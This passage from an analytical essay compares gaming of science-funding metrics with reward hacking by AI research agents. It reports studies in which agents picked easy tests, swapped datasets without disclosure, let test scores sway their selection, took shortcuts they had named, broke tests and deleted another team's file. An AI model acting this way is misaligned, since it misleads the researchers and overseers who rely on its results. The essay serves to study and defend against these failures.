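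Tong and colleagues took 200 papers and asked both Scientific Thinker and the model it started from for an idea about each. Three other language models voted on which idea had more potential impact, and Scientific Thinker's idea won 81.5% of the time. Nobody ran any of the experiments, so the study does not show whether the ideas work. Si and colleagues began their own project because, in their earlier studies, ideas from language models often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

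A comparison in the study also weakens the case that citations caused the gain. Tong and colleagues trained another version of Scientific Thinker with a judge that had never learned from citations, and that version's ideas won 73.0% of the time. An ordinary language model's judgments therefore produced most of the improvement, and learning from citations added 8.5 points. Those points were also measured by language models, which may share the judge's preferences.

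Scientific Thinker earns its reward before anyone cites its ideas, so citation clubs cannot help it directly. It could instead learn to write abstracts that sound like those of highly cited papers. Researchers do something similar in grant applications, which are also judged on promise.

### Choosing the test and the result

A scientist can make a result look better without falsifying anything, by choosing an easy test or reporting only the attempt that worked. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for such practices in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use existing language models to take a project from an idea to a finished paper, with an internal scoring step that selects among their attempts. Luo et al. invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, so the models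 could not have seen it.

They first offered the systems 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked them to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty groups. Without those scores the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread. British universities that moved their economists to a more lenient REF panel made a similar choice. The choice less clearly helped the system, because a high previous score is harder to beat. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty, and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any.

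Luo and colleagues next tested for data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. They secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had not seen the test labels should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had looked at those labels. Yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with examples it had generated itself, and some of its papers did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its runs, and neither paper mentioned it. A scientist who switched datasets without disclosing it could face a misconduct inquiry. The systems may have been saving time, since Agent Laboratory recorded faster training as its reason in one log, but the undisclosed switch would still mislead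 readers of the paper.

The researchers also offered two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the data so that one looked better. Neither system reliably reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended more on which measure the instructions listed first.

The strongest evidence concerns selection after the fact. Machine-learning researchers normally choose among methods by their performance on training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and ranked them by training and validation performance. They then reversed the test scores, so that the weakest experiment appeared to have the best test result, and asked each system's scoring step to pick a winner:

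| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test scores influence the choice, and The AI Scientist v2 did so in a large share of cases. The human equivalent is p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gave a publishable result. An automated system can make far more attempts than a person, so it has more chances to get a good result by luck.

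This was partly a design fault, because the developers had let the scoring step see the test results. The models in the study are also well behind current ones, but a more capable model might not solve the problem if it had the same information and the same instruction to pick the most promising result. Outsiders would often struggle to notice the problem. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. Luo and colleagues found that such records make these faults much easier to detect.

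### How often agents cheat

AI models seem to game their rewards much more often when a task gives them more freedom. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 tasks without suggesting that they cheat. The models hacked the reward in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones. The narrow tasks required working software, while the open-ended ones allowed claims that might leave little trace in the code. A university has similar freedom when it writes a REF impact case study, because it chooses both the achievement and the evidence for it.

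Prasad and colleagues measured a subtler kind of gaming with BaitBench, a set of artificial data-analysis tasks. In each task, an agent receives a table of training data and a public test, and is told to get the best score it can on that test. The researchers planted a shortcut that raises the public score but fails on a held-out check.

In one task, for example, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can learn the real relationship between the measurements and the answer, or it can look up the average answer for each entity. The lookup scores very well on the public test but is useless for the new entities in the held-out data.

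Across seven agents, two LLM judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's figure is flattering, because in more than half its runs it recorded no experiments at all. In the runs where it did, its rate was 46.8%. The type of shortcut mattered too:

| Planted shortcut | Runs classified as reward hacking |
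|---|---|
| The same entities appear in the training data and the public test | 82.5% |
| The training data contains near-copies of rows in the public test | 72.5% |
| There is no real pattern, so only fitting the public test's answers can raise the score | 16.3% |

Whether all of this was cheating is debatable. The basic instructions told agents to get the best score without using the test answers, but did not forbid looking up entities. An agent that looked them up followed its instructions and optimised a poor measure, much as Indonesian academics wrote conference papers when the promotion rules gave full credit for them. The judges' definition of reward hacking explicitly covered this kind of ordinary optimisation. Agents were much less likely to hack the third task, where the most direct method would have broken a stated rule.

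That defence does not apply to the half of the runs in which the prompt also warned agents against such shortcuts, including overlapping entities. With the warning, the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change. In the large majority of the runs that both judges called hacks, six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned its validity, and then submitted the solution anyway.

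Explicit rules may work better against blatant cheating. Prasad and colleagues ran a small experiment with PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a small language model to do well on a chosen test. The benchmark's designers had already caught agents training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had finished training. The second trick resembles a university hiring a productive professor just before the REF census date. The standard rules forbid both tricks, and Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating in four runs under them. When they removed four of the rules, agents cheated in four of five runs, and one reached 99.4% accuracy.

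They also ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents and saw no cheating, even after adding pressure to succeed and setting unattainable targets. Autoresearch gives agents detailed instructions for running experiments, and the agents can always find another small, legitimate change to try. Both experiments were too small to give reliable rates of cheating, but they suggest that scoring agents on experiments does not inevitably lead to it.

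The agents in BaitBench are no longer the newest models. For more recent ones, the best comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which a security company launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
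| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These are ordinary computer tasks, not research. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The agent met the measured target by harming something nobody was measuring, as a university might raise its research score by neglecting its teaching.

Google's two models differ enough to show that a developer's name is a poor guide to how its agents behave. The low rates at the top of the table are encouraging but may not carry over to research. Huang and colleagues found that the same models hacked about ten times as often when the task was open-ended, so a model that rarely cheats on ordinary chores could still cheat when it designs its own experiments. BaitBench and the tracker use different tasks and definitions, so comparing their figures cannot show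 whether newer models cheat less.

### Agents that took fewer shortcuts

Srikanth and colleagues found that an AI research agent selected for high scores came to game them less. In their system, AIDE², the agent rewrites the code that organises its search, memory and checks, while the underlying language model stays the same. After each rewrite, the system ran the new agent on a set of research tasks. The agent could see a public score while it worked, but the system kept a rewrite only if the agent did better on private data it never saw. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

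The researchers then tested agents from this lineage on an unfamiliar type of task, speeding up small programs called kernels that do the heavy calculation in AI training. Each agent tried to speed up a kernel running in isolation. The researchers put the kernel into a real training run and counted the result as reward hacking if the measured gain did not carry over. The reward hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the lineage and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

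Selection on private scores could plausibly explain the fall. A trick that worked only on the public score would not have helped an agent survive, just as a scientist would gain little from a lucky result if promotion depended on other people's replications. But the rewrites also added a reminder that the final score would come from unseen data, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which changes mattered. With only 38 test cases, the fall from 55% to 32% represents about nine cases, and the final agent's lead over the human-designed one is about three. All the agents came from a single lineage, and the last one still hacked the reward in nearly a third of cases.

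The evidence from Faraday is more detailed but less systematic. In one task, the missing figure showed whether an agent that had learned skills while exploring a video game could use them on new problems. Faraday ran the exploration phase and tested the skills it produced. Claude's best attempt instead supplied a ready-made library of skills that already included solutions to the target problems, so it did not really test whether the agent could apply what it had learned. In another task, the coding agent that Faraday was directing tried to build a network by hand after training had failed. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly.

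Falck and colleagues found these examples by looking at the runs in which the judge put Faraday furthest ahead, so they are weak evidence of how often it takes shortcuts. Faraday scored higher than Claude on supporting the paper's claim and matching its figure, but the two scored the same on scientific integrity, the criterion that covers cheating. The researchers suggest that judging a whole run afterwards may leave an agent less to exploit than a fixed test announced in advance. This is also the main argument for expert panels over formulas, but the study did not compare Faraday with an agent trained on a fixed score.

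## Where a trained model responds differently from a scientist

AI agents have gamed their scores in ways that research funders would recognise, such as choosing easy tests and reporting only the attempt that worked. But a model differs from a scientist in how strongly a reward affects it, what restrains it and how closely others can watch it. On the evidence so far, developers can use the history of science funding to anticipate the ways a measure can fail, but it is a poor guide to how quickly or badly the measure will fail and to whether safeguards that rely on reputation will work.

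### The case for transfer and the case against

The best argument for using the human record is that many of the failures come from the measure itself and don't depend on how people think. When a score contains noise, the winner tends to be overrated, in experiments as well as in journals. When a reward covers one task and ignores another, the ignored task suffers. Science funding also has decades of experience with what happens after a measure becomes routine, which AI research lacks.

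The best argument against applying these findings to AI agents is that the sizes of the effects depended on the people being measured. Italian professors cited themselves about a tenth more, and British papers from just before a deadline received 5% fewer citations. These effects were modest, but the people involved had limited time, cared about their standing and often wanted to do good work anyway. On some tests, AI agents have gamed the score in most runs. Not all the differences make agents worse, though. A developer can come close to reading everything an agent writes and can retrain it without the metric to see what changes, while a ministry can't read every note a scientist writes or rerun the 1990s without its funding formula.

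A safeguard that worked on scientists depended on some fact about them or their institutions. It will work on an AI agent only if that fact, called the safeguard's transfer condition, also holds in the agent's case.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

A committee appointing a professor may compare ten people. An automated search can compare a thousand ideas, because each one costs only some computing time. To see what difference this makes, suppose that the true values of research projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each project's score is its true value plus an independent error with the same spread, and someone picks the project with the highest score:

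| Projects compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The score is the sum of true value and error, each with a standard deviation of 1, so its own standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a thousand is 3.24 above. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the scores in the table. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the winner's score. Testing a hundred times as many candidates therefore roughly doubles both the exaggeration and the winner's true value. A developer whose errors followed this pattern should search widely, then halve the winning score to estimate the true value.

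*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general form of this result. If very large errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value keeps growing as the selected score rises.

Research scores can also contain more dangerous errors, such as a leaked test answer, that leave most ideas unaffected but give a few an enormous score. Suppose that one project in 500 has a flaw that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. Among ten projects, the chance that any has the flaw is only 2%, and the winner's expected true value is 1.07. Among a thousand, the chance is 86%, and if any project has the flaw, a flawed one almost always wins. The winner's expected true value falls to about 0.63, so the wider search produces a worse choice.

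Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that with some heavy-tailed errors the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and value are independent, and gives a case in which the expected value of what is selected falls to zero as the score rises. Funders may have seen a similar problem in physics, where membership of a giant collaboration gave some researchers huge numbers of citations that others did not get.

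Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the exaggeration in real systems. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, at most 39% of the proposed changes were real improvements, and in some settings only 4%. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

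Ordinary noise is therefore manageable, and a developer can correct it more easily than a funder can. Some evidence suggests that it also matters less than theory predicts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) points out that machine-learning benchmarks often stay informative after heavy reuse. One reason, given in its title, is that a change described in only a few words has little room for details that fit one particular test set. Neither point helps much against a rare, large flaw, which someone has to find by examining the winner.

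### What would restrain a model

Norway's formula paid researchers to split their results, but the extra work and the risk to their careers probably put them off. Neither would deter an AI agent. Some researchers probably also thought that splitting results was bad science, and only a norm like that could restrain an agent. Reputation is a weak substitute for such a norm, because sanctions are hard to enforce when people can copy or replace agents and run them under changing identities (Törnberg, 2026, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*).

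A model might still have something like professional norms. Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a theory that models learn to imitate human-like characters from the text they train on, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If the theory is right, a model could pick up the habits of a careful scientist. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents began with marketable claims and then dropped them for negative results. Seven of the eleven human collaborators had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and some collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was also a shortcut.

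Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested theories of human misconduct on models more directly. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. They told the agent to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

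Two Claude models never cheated. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. GPT-5.6 had never chosen a shortcut when the researchers asked it about workplace dilemmas, so its stated principles did not predict its behaviour.

Criminologists expect a visible guardian to deter people, but when Ozer and Nti told their agents that a human auditor would review every change, it had no clear effect. A scientist can imagine the consequences of a penalty and be deterred, but a penalty affects a model mainly by changing its weights, so a threat may do little if developers have not enforced it in training. The agents did not cheat in any of 280 further runs after Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests. That sentence changed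 what counted as success. Warnings worked much less well for Prasad and colleagues, perhaps because their agents still had instructions to maximise the flawed score.

A model can also show one kind of bias without another that usually accompanies it in human researchers. In one experiment in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose whichever defensible analysis best supported a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely moved, but one agent changed its written verdict. An auditor who checked only for slanted estimates would have passed that agent's work.

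Norms learned from text or instilled by a developer may therefore restrain some models, but these norms vary a great deal, so nobody should assume that a given model has them. A model may also follow them in some parts of a project and not in others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns of models that try to perform well only in ways that others can check, so the unchecked parts of research would suffer.

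### Selection without intent

Research can deteriorate even if nobody means to cheat. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) showed this in *The natural selection of bad science* by simulating 100 laboratories whose scientists are honest and never respond to incentives.

Each laboratory has a level of effort and a level of power, its chance of detecting a true effect. More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and only positive results on new hypotheses get published. At each step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten, judged mainly by publications, founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes.

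If W is power and e is effort, which runs from 1 to 100, the two main formulas are:

chance of starting a study in each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

false-positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

With power fixed at 0.8, they give these results:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Publications per 100 steps | Share of publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting level) | 63% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
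| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 (minimum) | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one in the table, so it founds more successors. Over a million steps, effort collapsed and most published findings became false. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and a failed one lowered the original laboratory's score by 100 times the value of a publication. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and their methods spread because they had the highest scores.

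Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found an error in the original code. With the error fixed, the simulated laboratories went through a period in which nearly all their studies were replications, because those were always publishable. Effort still fell during this period, until careless new research brought greater rewards than careless replication. Smaldino and McElreath confirmed in a 2023 correction that the main conclusion still held.

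The simulation probably describes training better than science. Natural selection needs variation, consequences and inheritance. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts vary, the reward favours some of them, and each update makes later attempts more like those. Scientists learn from many people, and appointment committees consider more than a publication count. In training, the score may be all that matters, and each update reinforces whatever raised it, even by accident. The shorter reasoning that Si and colleagues saw was a mild case of such an accident, since nobody had rewarded brevity.

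*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the general principle that we should expect a trained AI to have whatever patterns of thought led training to select them. People disagree about whether training produces a model that pursues reward or one with a collection of habits shaped by reward. Both kinds would score well in training, so a developer who searches a model's reasoning for an intention to cheat would miss a careless habit that training had selected.

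Decline is not inevitable, however. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) changes one assumption in the model, so that effort also helps a laboratory choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Bad science took over when the share of true hypotheses was fixed at 1% or 25%. When laboratories could raise the share from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort rose and false positives stayed near their minimum, because a laboratory that stopped thinking about its hypotheses had fewer positive results to publish.

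The bad outcome remained possible in their model too, and which outcome prevailed depended on where the laboratories started. Developers should check whether careful work raises an agent's score. In the run that Si and colleagues described, longer reasoning tended to lower it.

### An agent that marks its own work

Referees, editors and rival laboratories usually help decide whether a scientist's result counts, even if they see only the finished paper. An AI agent may design an experiment, run it, interpret the outcome and write the report with no one else involved.

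Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated datasets that contained no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test at the usual threshold would produce a "significant" result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, and the agent with the highest rate in 98%. Some agents corrected for the number of analyses they had tried, but the correction was inadequate because they had chosen which analyses to try after seeing the data.

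Agents also mislead themselves. In an *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) task that involved training a model quickly, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that was not real. Rerunning the same settings changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes an agent whose own checks gave a strong score to a model that the outside evaluation almost entirely rejected. The agent had made an honest mistake about a rule, and its run was the most extreme of 144.

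Even a correct overall score can hide serious errors. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) studied agents that were improving a wildfire simulation. The two best versions had nearly the same global score, but the top one gave badly wrong results for the northern forests and the other did not. They concluded that the agent that produced the candidates should not choose among them.

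An agent may report someone else's experiment as its own. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe an agent that looked through the jobs running on shared computers, mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results.

Expert panels worked partly because the universities did not grade themselves. A developer can meet that condition by running the evaluation separately, so that the agent cannot interfere with it. Making the graders independent of one another is harder. Törnberg warns that several agents may share an underlying model and its errors, in which case their agreement adds little evidence, much like citations among researchers in the same club.

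### Hours instead of years

Citations arrive slowly, so a scientist gets few chances to learn which kinds of paper attract them. An agent gets many more, such as the 40 rounds of feedback in Si and colleagues' training run. British universities, which are assessed every seven years, would need 280 years to get as many. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because universities can plan ahead and often changed their behaviour before a rule took effect. But a flaw in a training reward could still do damage before anyone had written a report on it.

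When experiments run quickly, it is also cheap to keep trying new setups. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that another trial of an experiment with AI agents takes seconds and costs pennies, while there may be thousands of defensible ways to set it up. A researcher studying human volunteers has as much freedom in principle but soon runs out of money.

A further effect falls on whoever has to check the results. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model a journal or conference that can check only some of the claims it receives. Let q be the share it can check, and r the variance of the errors in unchecked scores divided by the variance of true merit. The correlation between scores and merit is then

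ρ = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

If errors vary as much as merit, r is 1. A journal that can check everything has a correlation of 1. If submissions rise to five times what it can check, q falls to 0.2 and the correlation to 0.78. (The formula averages checked and unchecked judgements. If the journal checks each paper either fully or not at all, the figure is 0.75.)

The same model includes an author who divides effort between real work and polishing the unchecked score. As q falls, polishing is rewarded more often, and beyond a certain point the author's best strategy is to do no real work. You and colleagues stress that this can happen while a journal's scores still look trustworthy. Their threshold depends on simplifying assumptions about how effort is rewarded, so it is a warning rather than a forecast. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, add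 that unchecked false results may become training data for the next generation of models, a danger with no close human parallel.

### What a developer can do that a funder cannot

A developer can keep a record of everything an agent did. Luo and colleagues found that auditors catch far more faults with such a record than with the paper alone. For example, an auditor can easily spot selective reporting by comparing the paper with every result the agent obtained.

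Agents can also repeat a decision without remembering having made it before. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct for selective analysis. After an agent has chosen an analysis, they reset the agent and give it many random subsamples of the data. They compare how often it chooses the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it does so overall. In data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as it did overall, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. That multiplier would turn a reported p-value of 0.03 into 0.073, which is no longer significant.

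In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly the intended 5%. It works only if the agent's choices follow a stable pattern and the instructions stay the same whatever the data show, and it requires many extra runs. It could not be used with a human economist, who would remember the first analysis.

Control groups are also easier to arrange for models than for scientists. Butler had to look for Australian organisations that happened to fall outside the publication formula, whereas a developer can train two copies of the same model on different rewards, compare them, and go back to the earlier version if both turn out badly. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) uses another kind of control. It repeats an entire search on data from which the researchers have removed any real pattern. The best score in those searches shows what luck alone can achieve, and a real result has to beat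 it.

These advantages only help if whoever controls the agent chooses to use them. A researcher who wants a particular answer can rerun the agent privately until it gives one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration doesn't prevent this, because the researcher may have tried the analysis on an available model before registering it. It proposes registering the plan for a model that does not exist yet.

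### Institutions for research agents

Several groups proposed in 2026 to organise research agents as a scientific community, with institutions that replace the norms agents lack. The most developed proposal is Asaria and colleagues' "society of researchers", which has about ten thousand agents. A few hundred of them act as principal investigators and compete for computing time. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each invited investigator can write a proposal or decline with reasons. Three LLM judges score the proposals for method, value and boldness, and the best get grants before the work begins.

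Paying in advance removes some of the pressure to produce a positive result, because a group keeps its grant even if its experiment fails. To address the problem of agents marking their own work, the society also funds "skeptics", who try to replicate or refute other groups' work and never exchange messages with them. In the society's first project, one group reported a method for training a language model with about 30% less computing. Other groups tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened a new call to settle it.

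That is encouraging, but Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with a simpler arrangement given the same resources. The society has also created new problems. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, because agents can write them with so little effort. Investigators' reputations depend on whether their projects succeed, so judges who see those reputations could end up rewarding results again. Where judges do see them, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) found in simulations that lotteries reduced false discoveries when only rigorous laboratories could enter. Asaria and colleagues' lottery would offer the same protection only if the judges could recognise rigour.

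Asaria and colleagues describe two other systems, MACC and ClawdLab, that intervene at different points. MACC rewards results and successful reproductions of them, so checking can earn a reward, but the reward still depends on the outcome. In ClawdLab, a critic reviews tasks within a laboratory before the laboratory commits resources to them.

Törnberg addresses norms and identity more directly. In MoltJournal, his experimental journal for AI agents, the human or organisation operating an agent is accountable for it, so replacing the agent does not erase its record. Operators earn the right to submit papers by providing reviews. The journal judges whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important, and it seeks varied reviewers to reduce shared errors. Törnberg accepts that giving credit for reviews could encourage superficial reviews or collusion, and he reports no results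 yet. He proposes to test such rules by giving matched populations of agents the same tasks under different institutions, which no government could do with its scientists.

You et al. focus on speed. They want AI reviewers to rerun code and check evidence, so that a journal can verify more claims. A model that predicts human reviewers' scores produces more judgements but doesn't verify more claims. Jimenez et al. agree that verification should come first, and warn that if everyone uses the same models to do research and assess it, proposals may win by resembling past work.

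These institutions mainly govern agents that developers have already trained, and they do not remove the problem of selection. A developer could later reward agents in training for winning grants or publishing papers. Grants and accepted papers would then be another proxy, and the agents would learn whatever persuades the judges.

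## Safeguards that change what is counted or how much hangs on it

A funder who suspects that researchers are gaming a measure can change what the measure counts or reduce how much depends on it. Funders have capped the number of works they consider, excluded suspect citations and journals, adjusted for field, combined several indicators, lowered the stakes and sometimes dropped a measure. Few of these changes had a control group, so the evidence that they worked is mostly weaker than the evidence of the gaming that prompted them. Comparing like with like and withdrawing a bad measure carry over well to AI agents. Lowering the stakes does not, at least if it means simply shrinking the reward, because a common training method ignores the reward's size.

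### Caps on the works considered

A cap on the number of works an evaluator counts removes the reward for volume. Splitting one strong article into four weaker ones could raise a team's score from 3 to 4 under Norway's formula, but would cut it to 1 if the funder counted only the team's best work. The evaluator also has less to read and can spend longer on each work.

The UK has used caps the longest. For REF 2021, a department submitted an average of 2.5 outputs per researcher. Research Professional News' *Could revamped REF rules help researcher career development?* reports that most institutions treated the choice of outputs as an optimisation problem. The funders then planned to drop the limits for REF 2029, which the Royal Historical Society warned could concentrate research in a few "star performers", according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2029*. Times Higher Education's *REF 2029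 downgrades research culture, restores five output limit* reports that the funders later brought back a recommended maximum of five outputs, but no minimum. A university can exceed five with a written justification, according to the University of York's *REF 2029 condensed guidance*. These caps limited what the panels counted but didn't stop researchers from publishing more before each deadline.

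China's 2020 reforms also required evaluators to judge researchers by a few "representative works" rather than a full list of publications. As with the ban on cash bonuses, national totals can't show whether the rule helped.

Caps became popular again in 2026 because AI had made papers easy to write. Several of the new caps limit submissions, mainly to protect reviewers' time. In October, arXiv, the largest preprint server, restricted each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap. Before AI, most people could write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators only had to deal with the few who submitted far more. By September 2026, monthly submissions had doubled in two years and were generating almost 9,000 support tickets. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv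 was also seeing more thin papers and more "salami slicing", where researchers split a single study into several papers. The Norwegian evaluators had looked for salami slicing a decade earlier and found no evidence of it.

Two computer science conferences introduced caps too. STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, allows each author five submissions. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20. It also lets authors submit only one paper that has no co-author qualified to review for the conference. Submissions rose at all three venues:

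| Venue | Main limit | Submissions before | Submissions under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Two a month per submitter | 40,363 (September 2026) | 42,152 (October 2026) |
| STOC 2027 | Five per author | About 800 (2026) | 1,665 |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 per author | About 20,000 (2026) | About 60,000 |

arXiv received a record number of submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth. The total may also be the wrong measure, because the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council told Gault that a relatively small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If the cap restrains those authors, moderators may benefit even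 while the total rises.

The cap leaves plenty of room for growth, because it allows each submitter 24 papers a year and doesn't limit the number of submitters. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, complaining that the pace of publication will depend on how much time volunteers have, when researchers using AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. She also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit. That gives authors a reason to hold back weak work, which researchers did not have when they sent *Science* papers with little chance of acceptance in the hope of a cash bonus.

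STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The actual number was above that range, so the cap clearly did not hold submissions near their old level, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it. ICLR's limit of 20 papers per author could not have reduced the total much, since fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded it the year before. ICLR says 20 is far more than a reasonable number, but that a lower limit at short notice might have hurt junior researchers in large groups. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises a similar worry about STOC. If a professor has seven papers with seven students, two of the students can't submit theirs with the professor's name on it.

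ICLR's limit for newcomers is more precisely targeted. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author who was qualified to review. The conference rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. But a newcomer can avoid the limit by listing a qualified reviewer as a co-author. ICLR acknowledges that this creates an incentive for "gift authorships", which resemble the borrowed names that Abramo and colleagues suspected in Italy.

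STOC also increased the work required to submit each paper. Authors must be human, put their names on the paper and post it publicly. One of them must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining it. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the recording, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Computational Complexity predicts that the rule will discourage people who generate papers with a few prompts, but raises the concern that it will disadvantage authors who are not native English speakers.

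*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who advise hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, plus any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand them. A cap like this achieves little if nobody reads the works that remain. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked each applicant for a single paper, and he isn't sure his colleagues always read it.

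Caps worked on scientists partly because a person could produce only a few candidates to choose from. An AI agent can run a thousand experiments and submit the best three, so a cap on submissions leaves most of the exaggeration caused by picking the highest score. A developer can also evade a cap per agent by running more copies. STOC avoids this by requiring human authors, which ties the limit to people, and a developer could instead tie it to a whole training run or project. A cap is still useful in training because it removes the reward for splitting results into more submissions and lets the developer spend the same grading budget on fewer pieces of work. But the grader should see how many attempts the agent made before choosing what to submit.

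### Exclusions and delisting

Excluding self-citations is the simplest way to remove suspect items from a count. In the earlier example, where a researcher raised an h-index from 5 to 6 with two self-citations, this rule would return the index to 5. It would not remove the same two references if a colleague had added them as a favour. A broader rule that also excludes citations from co-authors would catch some of those favours, but it would remove legitimate citations too.

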